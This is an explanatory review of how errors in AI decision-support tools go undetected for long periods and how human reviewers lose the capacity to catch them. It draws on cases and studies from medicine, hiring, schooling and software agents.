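# Long-run undetected error in AI decision-support and the loss of human capacity to check it

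## What it means to rely on AI advice and to check it

Decision-support software gives a person a prediction, alert, ranking or recommendation but formally leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals, airlines, software companies and personnel departments use it, and most of them rely on a reviewer, who can accept, correct or reject the output, to notice errors. But an error may go unrecognised for months or years, and in that time the people who could have recognised it may lose the ability to do so.

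*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) describes two typical arrangements. In a hospital, a program analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that there is a bleed. A radiologist or emergency doctor interprets the images and decides what to do, often within minutes. In hiring, applicants record video answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, produces a fit score between 0 and 100 percent. A hiring manager uses the scores to choose whom to interview in person, and is free to ignore them.

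### What the human check should add

Human oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank from least to most demanding. The least demanding is handover, in which the radiologist reads the scans alone if the CT program breaks down. Error detection is harder because the program is running and looks normal, and the radiologist has to see that a patient is bleeding even though the program shows a low probability. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person and the program together do better than either would alone. This requires the person to override wrong outputs and also leave correct ones in place, because overruling the program at random adds mistakes.

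US and EU law both include this expectation. US law exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and one condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time for such a review. The CT program would fail a different condition, because it analyses medical images. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. *Article 14* takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk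 uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I.

These rules give the reviewer an opportunity to catch errors, but the law barely addresses whether a given reviewer is able to. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the AI Act requires competent, trained overseers but does not specify how they stay competent once AI does the routine work.

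### Three ways a check can fail

Suppose a radiologist signs off on a scan in which the program missed a bleed. The record shows only the signature and the missed bleed, but the error could come from any of three problems that Gan and Gan distinguish: deference to the program, loss of awareness of the current situation, or loss of skill.

A radiologist who defers to the AI could find the bleed but stops looking because the AI gave it a low probability. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias can lead to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, as with the bleed. It can also lead to commission errors, where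 a person follows wrong advice, for instance by treating a patient for a haemorrhage that is not there.

A skilled and sceptical person can still lose track of the situation. A senior radiologist who takes over mid-shift because the program has crashed, for example, may not know which patients are waiting or which scans a colleague has already read. Human-factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports the same problem among programmers who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. The programmers grow distant from the code they are supposed to review, and then struggle to find and fix even simple faults in it.

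When the problem is lost skill, the radiologist looks carefully and has all the information but still does not recognise the bleed, after years of reading scans on which software had already marked the suspicious places. Strictly, deskilling means losing a skill one once had. A trainee who has only ever seen marked scans may never have acquired it. The hospital is then equally exposed to missed errors, but the trainee needs teaching rather than a refresher. In both cases the person lacks what Gan and Gan call verification capacity, the task-specific ability to detect a given kind of error without the automated check. How often AI use erodes this capacity is contested.

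Deference, lost situation awareness and lost skill call for different remedies. Among the measures Mitchell and colleagues list, the natural ones for deference are having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and scrapping productivity targets that reward quick approval. For lost situation awareness, displays can present a complete unit of work at once so that the reviewer can judge related steps together. For lost skill, reviewers can retrain and work regularly with the AI switched off. The list comes from a position paper that draws on earlier research and does not test the measures in long use. Even if particular measures disappoint, matching the remedy to the problem matters. A radiologist who can no longer recognise a subtle bleed will still get it wrong if asked to record a judgement before seeing the program's wrong answer, and extra practice does little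 for one who reads scans well but defers to the program anyway.

Unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the AI off, helps to distinguish these cases. The radiologist who defers to the AI should do well alone. One who has lost track should do well after some time to catch up, and one who has lost the skill will do badly no matter how much time they are given. Real reviewers can have all of these problems at once.

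### Over-reliance is a comparison

Relying on advice means acting on it, which is fine if the advice is good. Reliance is well calibrated when a person's trust matches the system's actual reliability in the given situation, a standard that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes from earlier work on automation. It is harder to say when reliance has become excessive.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that one would have solved better alone. Many studies instead count how many wrong suggestions a person accepts, which Hunter and colleagues find incomplete because it leaves out what the person would have done without the AI. One of their examples is a program that drafts replies to patients' emails. Suppose two doctors each send a draft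 containing the same medical mistake. One would have written a correct reply unaided, so that doctor was over-reliant. The other, who shares the misconception and would have made the same mistake anyway, accepted wrong advice but did no worse than without the AI. Under-reliance is failing to use advice that is better than one's own judgement. An organisation also has to decide what "better" means, since a fast and fairly accurate answer is sometimes better than a slow and more accurate one.

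An experiment on prescribing shows how much the choice of comparison affects the result. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree nine simulated patients each. Every scenario included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The students worked through some scenarios with no alerts, some with correct alerts, and some with faulty software that missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

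| Condition | Dangerous medicine missed | Safe medicine wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students missed 77.8 percent of the dangerous medicines with the faulty software and about half with no software, so the faulty alerts account for roughly 29 points of the total. False warnings did more damage by this measure, with an excess of about 57 points, even though the researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. Most of the students rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair, and real prescriptions do not each contain a planted danger. The differences between the conditions are therefore more useful than the absolute rates, which are a poor guide to error rates on a hospital ward.

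Hunter's definition measures people against their own present ability, which can decline. A doctor who follows bad advice but would have done better alone counts as over-reliant. If five years later the same doctor has lost the ability to do better and follows the same bad advice, this no longer counts as over-reliance, even though the patient gets the same wrong answer. A fall in over-reliance over the years is therefore an improvement only if unaided performance has not declined.

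The definition is also harder to apply than a count, because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision with and without advice. Researchers therefore need either a comparison condition, as in the prescribing experiment, or a reliance drill, in which an organisation plants mistakes in the AI's output that a competent person should catch.

### Measuring how well someone checks

A reviewer who sorts AI outputs into wrong and right can go astray in two directions, so any fair score needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags by mistake. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology concerned with picking out signals from noise, combines them into a sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

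d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z gives the point on the standard bell curve that has a given share of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. z is positive for shares above one half and negative for shares below it.

If 100 of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong and a reviewer flags 80 of them, the hit rate is 80 percent. If the reviewer also flags 45 of the 900 correct outputs, the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. Since z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645, d′ is 0.842 − (−1.645), or about 2.49.

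The formula assumes that every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags any output that arouses more suspicion than a personal threshold, and d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, in units of the spread within each group. The threshold is separate from the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends distinguishing the two when studying human oversight of AI. If our reviewer became more suspicious and flagged 95 percent of the wrong outputs but also 20 percent of the correct ones, d′ would still be 2.49. The reviewer would catch 15 more errors and hold up 135 more correct outputs, with no gain in skill. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless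 objection, which d′ does not measure.

This is why the hit rate alone is misleading. A reviewer who rejects everything catches all 100 wrong outputs but also rejects all 900 correct ones, so they aren't distinguishing between the two. Whenever a reviewer flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, the two z values cancel and d′ is zero. (At exactly 100 percent, z is infinite, so analysts adjust the rates slightly before calculating.) A reviewer who approves everything has no more skill but is harder to spot, because 90 percent of their approvals in this example would be right.

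The formula assumes that the reviewer's suspicion varies as much across wrong outputs as across correct ones. When it doesn't, Gan and Gan advise using a modified index. A d′ also applies only to the kind of error the reviewer was tested on. Someone who reliably spots wrong doses may still miss most subtly wrong diagnoses.

### Bainbridge's irony

The worry that automation weakens people's ability to check it is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of it and discusses chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, and then leave that operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator is left mostly with monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it does not work.

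Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one", yet has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. They develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. An operator who has not been controlling the process also needs time to learn its current state before taking over. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

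Monitoring an automated system is hard because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. A deeper difficulty, which applies especially to AI advice, is that an organisation installs the computer because it decides better than the operator does, then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding correctly. Bainbridge called this task impossible. The operator can at most judge whether the result seems acceptable.

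Early success can hide these problems. The people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run such plants by hand, and Bainbridge feared that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Bainbridge also suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge's suggestions included a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that was not possible, practice on a simulator.

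*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's studies and contains no measurements of skill before and after automation. Bainbridge knew that automatic control can camouflage a developing fault by compensating for it, and wanted systems to "fail obviously". Even so, the plants in the paper do eventually go visibly out of control if they drift far enough, whereas AI decision-support may give wrong advice without ever failing visibly. In the hiring example, poor audio makes the transcripts worse, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and some of them receive lower scores than they deserve. The hiring manager sees an ordinary number between 0 and 100 and invites somebody else. Nothing alerts the manager to the error or requires anyone to take over, and every month the manager gets a little more used to trusting the score. What happens to an organisation,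 and to the people it relies on to catch mistakes, when the advice is wrong for a long time and nobody knows?

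## How errors in decision-support stay hidden

Wrong advice can go undetected for years, even when the reviewers are skilled and attentive, because they often never see evidence of the mistake. If a hiring program scores a weak applicant too high, the manager finds out at the interview. But if it scores a strong applicant too low, the manager invites somebody else, the applicant takes a job elsewhere, and the company never learns of the mistake.

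### Outcomes that appear only after action

Medicine has the same asymmetry, because a doctor who decides against a biopsy doesn't find out, at least for a while, whether the patient had the disease that the biopsy would have shown. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) works out mathematically how this affects someone trying to learn whether a machine's advice is better than their own judgement.

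In the model, a doctor and a machine each form an opinion on every patient. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than they are, but has some belief about which is more likely. The doctor weighs the two opinions according to that belief and does a biopsy if the disease seems likely enough. After a biopsy, the doctor learns whether the patient has the disease and updates the belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Without a biopsy, the belief doesn't change.

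Suppose a better machine would flag 90 percent of sick patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, a worse machine would flag 60 and 20 percent, and a doctor working alone would flag 75 and 15 percent. Each time a biopsy confirms the disease in a patient the machine flagged, the odds that the machine is the better kind rise by half (90/60 = 1.5). Each time a biopsy reveals a false alarm, the odds halve (10/20 = 0.5).

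Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the machine is the better kind. It flags 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones. A doctor who trusts it biopsies the flagged patients and sees as many false alarms as hits. Trust falls because a false alarm lowers it by more than a hit raises it. Most of the evidence in the machine's favour concerns the 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared, but nobody biopsied them. Eventually the doctor goes back to relying on their own judgement and biopsies some patients the machine had cleared. Many turn out to be healthy, so trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends when the machine is better and the disease is rare.

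| | Disease is rare | Disease is common |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is better | Belief swings forever | Doctor learns the truth |
| Machine is worse | Doctor learns the truth | Doctor may settle on the truth or on the wrong answer |

With these numbers, "rare" means below about 16 percent of patients for the better machine and below about 36 percent for the worse one.

The bottom right cell describes an error that can last indefinitely. If 500 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, the worse machine flags 300 of them along with 100 healthy patients. A doctor who trusts the machine sees three correct flags for every false alarm and trusts it more. The 200 sick patients it missed go home without a biopsy, although the doctor working alone would have missed only 125. A more sceptical doctor would have kept relying on their own judgement and discovered that the machine was worse, so the outcome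 depends on the doctor's starting belief and on luck.

The advice does this damage because it determines which outcomes the doctor sees. A doctor who always acted on their own judgement, and only noted the machine's advice, would eventually learn the truth. In *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press release from ESMT Berlin, the two researchers' business school, Gurkan therefore recommends learning from the machine constantly, not just selectively.

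The model is deliberately simple. Its doctor never orders a biopsy just to test the machine and infers nothing from how many patients the machine clears. The model also assumes that missed patients never come back with symptoms, though in real hospitals many do. The proof shows that an attentive, rational person can fail to learn, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

### Harm that comes late or thinly spread

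Even when the outcome appears, it may come too late or be too ambiguous for anyone to trace it to the advice. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. British general practitioners (GPs) use the score to decide whether to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The recommended threshold for offering them was a 20 percent risk until 2014, when it fell to 10 percent.

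The company TPP had built QRISK2 into SystmOne, its patient-record software. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) explains that some clinical codes were missing and others were not translated correctly between QRISK2's coding system and SystmOne's. The formula was sound, but since 2009 it had been using wrong information about some patients.

TPP identified the errors in April 2016, according to a letter from NHS England reprinted in the trade magazine Pulse's *In full*, but the letter doesn't explain how. TPP itself reported the fault to the health service's information centre, and the medicines regulator heard of it on 26 April, according to Management in Practice. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that, according to GP leaders, pop-up messages had already been warning of possible inaccuracy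 for some months, and that the calculator stayed in use until the regulator told TPP to disable it. The first lists of affected patients went back only to October 2015 and had around 20 names per practice. The final estimate was about 100 patients in each of 2,600 practices, or 260,000 to 270,000 people.

A hundred patients per practice over seven years is little more than one a month. A heart attack in a patient with a score of 8 percent does not show that the score was wrong, since about 8 in every 100 such patients should have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Finding the fault from outcomes would have meant following thousands of patients for years. Comparing scores would have been much quicker. The online version of QRISK2 was unaffected, and so was the SystmOne version if the GP typed in the data by hand. Recalculating one affected patient's score either way would have exposed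 the discrepancy, but a busy GP had no reason to do that.

Most of the errors were small, and the regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients to be low. The risk was greatest for patients whom an error had moved across a treatment threshold.

### Alerts that stop appearing

A missing alert is harder to notice than a wrong score, which appears on the screen where someone might question it. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four alert failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

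Amiodarone, a heart drug, can damage the thyroid, so one alert reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken it for a year without a recent test. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which still checked for code 40. Existing patients' records kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients' records had the new code, but their first reminders were not due for a year, so the fault had no visible effect until then. After that, the number of alerts slowly declined as new patients replaced old ones.

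Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the system to others. The alert failed to appear for several test patients, and the hospital fixed it the next day. Over more than three years it had appeared 23,519 times, against an expected 33,293, a shortfall of 9,774. (The number of patients was smaller, since one patient can set off the same alert repeatedly.)

The researchers then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked for unusual patterns. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Backup tapes showed that someone had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, concerning the child's sex and smoking status. Neither condition had a value to match, so no child could satisfy the rule. The reminder was missing for 850 days, during which it should have appeared about 177,000 times. Someone later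 removed the conditions, again without recording the change, so the fault ended before anyone knew about it.

The other two faults produced too many alerts, and users complained almost immediately. After one software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. The hospital fixed that fault within days. The other fault produced many needless suggestions to prescribe drugs such as aspirin, and the hospital fixed it within three weeks.

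Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reports on how the system was performing. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are. If anything, it misses the ones that users don't notice. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine further cases from a range of healthcare organisations, including alerts that failed to appear.

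### Records that the advice has shaped

To audit an AI system, an organisation compares the system's outputs with a record of the right answers. That record is often the decisions of reviewers who had already seen the AI's advice. Suppose an auditor of the faulty software in Lyell's prescribing experiment had taken the prescriptions of the students who used it as the right answers. The auditor would have concluded that the software was right not to flag more than three-quarters of the dangerous medicines. Prescriptions from the students who had no software would have been a better standard, though still a poor one.

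Retraining can make this worse. If the company in the hiring example retrains its program on people hired since the program came into use, the new data will contain few of the good applicants the program ranked too low. If the company also treats "not invited" as a sign of poor fit, the program will learn to repeat its mistakes.

Acting on the advice can also destroy the evidence needed to check it. When GPs reviewed their QRISK2 patients, they found that some were taking statins and had a corrected score below 10 percent. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so nobody could tell whether such a patient had never needed the drug or needed it and was benefiting from it. NHS England suggested that GPs tell these patients that their correct untreated score was unknown, and let them choose between continuing the drug and a trial without it.

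An auditor can avoid the problem by using a record that doesn't depend on the advice. Researchers eventually used such records to measure the effect of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to examine. US regulators approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for it in 2002. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5 percent of screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74 percent of those in Medicare patients by 2008. Early support had come from laboratory studies of how many cancers the software marked on selected images. Two comparisons in ordinary practice, published in 2007 and 2011, found no improvement, but they were relatively small and focused on older women.

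The larger study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), linked 625,625 mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009 to tumour registries, which record cancers no matter who found them. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if a radiologist had called the mammogram normal and the registry showed a breast cancer within the next year. The clinic's record from the day of the screening would have shown only a normal result.

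Radiologists caught 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The software made no difference to how well they cleared healthy women. With it, they found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early non-invasive cancer (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000 mammograms), but no more invasive cancers. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software caught 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result. The study was not randomised, and clinics may have used the software more for difficult cases.

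The software brought no measurable gain in accuracy, at a cost of more than $400 million a year. It was not broken, and its lack of benefit went unrecognised. No radiologist could have noticed this from experience. About 5 in 1,000 mammograms in the study belonged to women with cancer, so even if the two-point difference was real, it meant one extra missed cancer per 10,000 mammograms, and the average radiologist contributed only about 2,300 mammograms to the study.

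### One model, many teams

Comparing teams is a natural way to look for errors, but it fails if they all use the same system. Suppose each team's error rate is the sum of a part that comes from the shared model, *s*, and a local part, *l*. The difference between teams 1 and 2 is then

(*s* + *l*₁) − (*s* + *l*₂) = *l*₁ − *l*₂

Comparing two results does not reveal an error they share, however large it is. A practice that compared its heart-risk scores with those of another SystmOne practice would have found nothing odd, because both sets of scores had the same fault. The mammography study could compare aided readings with unaided ones because 82 of the radiologists never used the software and 107 used it only some of the time. By 2012, radiologists were using it for 83 percent of the screening mammograms in the same research network, which left few unaided readings.

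Businesses that use current AI may face the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to Leach (2026) in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, most of them rely on a few model providers, and products that look different may run on the same underlying model. A second product may therefore not provide an independent check, and one change by a provider can alter the work of many companies at once. The article gives no figures for this concentration. Leach works for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and a software vendor contributed to the article.

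### Recent cases

The Boston alerts, QRISK2 and the mammography software are all older technology. The alerts were rules written by people, QRISK2 is a statistical formula, and the mammography software dates from the 1990s. But their faults stayed hidden because of how the work was organised, and newer AI hasn't changed that.

In 2025 an AI system mis-scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts school tests. A teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores in mid-July, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, and the testing contractor had corrected the scores by early August. A school official re-marked three essays. Two were out by one and two points, which could pass for ordinary disagreement between markers, but the third had received 0 out of 7 and deserved a 6. Essay scoring is closer to full automation than to decision-support,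 but the case shows that it helps errors surface when results reach people who can judge the work for themselves. The state gives school districts the preliminary results and a period in which to dispute them.

The other recent case concerns recruitment at the US immigration enforcement agency ICE, which was trying to hire 10,000 officers in autumn 2025 and used an AI tool to pick out applicants with police experience. Recruits with that experience needed only four weeks of online training, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*. The tool also put people without police experience in that group, and many of them went to field offices without proper training. The account comes from two unnamed officials who spoke to NBC News for *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026).

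Both errors were discovered within months. Current AI systems have not been in use long enough for many errors to stay hidden for seven years, and the press reports the quickly discovered ones first. We therefore cannot estimate from these two cases how many longer-lasting errors remain undiscovered.

### How long a random audit takes

Regular audits of randomly chosen decisions avoid several of these problems, provided the auditors work without seeing the AI's advice. But they can be very slow. As an illustration, suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions a week with AI support and 0.5 percent of them are wrong, which is 5 errors a week. Auditors re-examine 2 percent of all decisions and recognise 40 percent of the errors they see. The number of errors they catch each week is

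1,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.04

On average, then, the auditors first catch an error after 1/0.04 = 25 weeks, by which time the organisation has made 125 errors. If they recognise only 20 percent of errors, both figures double, to 50 weeks and 250 errors.

These are averages, and results would vary widely by chance. With the original numbers, half of such organisations would catch their first error within about 17 weeks, but one in ten would wait more than a year. After the first quarter, 59 percent would have an audit report showing no errors, which could easily reassure a manager even though 65 errors had gone through.

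The expected number of errors before the first catch is 1/(0.02 × 0.4) = 125, however common errors are. If the system made errors a tenth as often, it would still make 125 on average before the first catch, but they would take almost five years to accumulate.

Finding one error does not reveal a pattern, either. An auditor who finds a single wrong decision will probably correct it and move on. If it takes three similar errors before anyone suspects a common cause, the average wait is 75 weeks and 375 errors, and someone still has to compare the three cases. The Boston researchers found the missing lead reminders by plotting totals, which made the 850-day gap obvious.

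An organisation can choose to audit a larger share of decisions by paying for more auditors, but the 40 percent catch rate depends on whether the auditors can recognise this kind of error. If they share the AI's misconception, the rate may be close to zero, and auditing every decision would catch almost none of these errors.

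## Why skilled reviewers miss AI errors

A reviewer who knows enough to recognise an error can still approve it. Reviewers' attention drifts because most of an AI system's output is right, and they usually see the AI's answer before forming their own.

### People miss rare things more often

Baggage screeners and radiologists look for things that are almost never there. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used simulated baggage to test how this rarity affects searches. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that researchers have since found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

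Skilled reviewers miss errors partly because people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017) cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had not looked directly at the area around more than a third of the tumours they missed. People may also demand stronger evidence before deciding they have found something. Their minds wander too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of displays, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

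A reviewer who demands stronger evidence before objecting will have a lower hit rate without any loss of skill. If the reviewer from the earlier d′ example flags only 1 percent of correct outputs instead of 5 percent, the hit rate drops from 80 to 56 percent while d′ stays at 2.49. Ending the search early does more damage, because the reviewer approves errors without having looked at them, and d′ falls as well. In either case, a reviewer who misses many rare errors may still have the skill to find them.

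The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), the only one that raised detection was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. This also raised false alarms.

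Adding reviewers can increase the number of missed errors if the majority decides. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1 percent of them, and majority votes missed more than individuals did. This can happen because, if each of three people independently misses a target 60 percent of the time, at least two of them will miss it about 65 percent of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). An organisation could instead take a second look whenever any reviewer objects, but this would produce more false alarms.

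People who review AI output are also handicapped because they seldom know what kind of error to expect. *How did I miss that?* (2017) reports an experiment in which people searched for specific objects and for anything belonging to a broad category. When the category targets were rarer than the specific objects, people missed 37.5 percent of the category targets and 5 percent of the specific objects. Checking a report for "anything wrong" is closer to searching for a broad category.

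### Why a better AI can be harder to check

If rare errors are easier to miss, improving an AI system makes each remaining error more likely to get past the reviewer. Wolfe's miss rates give a rough idea of the size of this effect, although the rates for AI advice will differ.

| | AI wrong half the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 outputs | 500 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 7% | 30% |
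| Errors that get through | 35 | 3 |

The better system is still much safer, with 3 errors getting through instead of 35. But the reviewer now catches 70 percent of errors, down from 93 percent. A manager who assumed that the reviewer would still miss only 7 percent would expect 0.7 errors to get through, less than a quarter of the actual number.

Patrick Hall, an AI specialist at George Washington University's business school, told American Banker that if people check a system every day and never find anything wrong, "your brain will tune out". *Another potential AI problem*, the article that quotes him, also reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals, 34 percent of whom chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how many errors the banks' reviewers miss.

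### When the answer is already on the screen

Seeing an AI's answer changes how even experts weigh the evidence. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers rated mammograms with help from a program that sometimes gave deliberately wrong suggestions. When the suggestions were correct, readers were right about 80 percent of the time. When they were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent for inexperienced readers, 24.8 percent for moderately experienced readers and only 45.5 percent for very experienced readers. The drop overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct ones presumably raised accuracy above what readers would have achieved with no suggestions.

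Knowing that an AI can be wrong gives people little protection against its errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a chatbot was right most of the time but not always, and had them question it about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The chatbot used an old model, GPT-3.5, and few of the participants knew the subjects. They gave the chatbot's answer a 53 percent chance of being right before the conversation and 81 percent afterwards. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, but they still got 71 percent of the questions right, compared with the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting every answer. In a second experiment, people who checked a system's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

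Disagreeing with an AI also takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

When software fails to raise an alert, the screen shows no answer to disagree with, and people tend to assume that nothing is wrong. This would help explain why the students in Lyell's prescribing experiment missed dangerous medicines more often with faulty software than with none. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites earlier automation research that found people pay less attention to whatever a machine is already monitoring.

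Omissions are not always harder to catch than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on missing information as on false statements. Doctors know roughly what a draft message should contain, but they may have no reason to look for a problem when a system fails to alert them.

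### Checking an agent's work

AI agents give reviewers more to check because a mistake can occur in any of dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right figure. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

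In the second study, participants judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct answer, because the agent can follow one and still misread a price. Participants recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers when a flowchart summarised the agent's steps, and 65 percent when the display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

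The researchers built the better display into a new interface for the third study. Participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly with it and 73 percent with the old one, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful difference. But when participants approved a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. The green ticks beside each requirement may have caused this, since the interface showed one whenever the agent classed the requirement as met. With 12 participants these estimates are imprecise, but an organisation that judged the interface by its reviewers' confidence would have been misled.

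*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which programmers made similar mistakes. Thirty-six people each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

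In 65 of the 71 cases the programmer went beyond the compulsory check, but often in ways that could not have exposed the fault. One defect, for example, made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the task's example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases programmers produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of these they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

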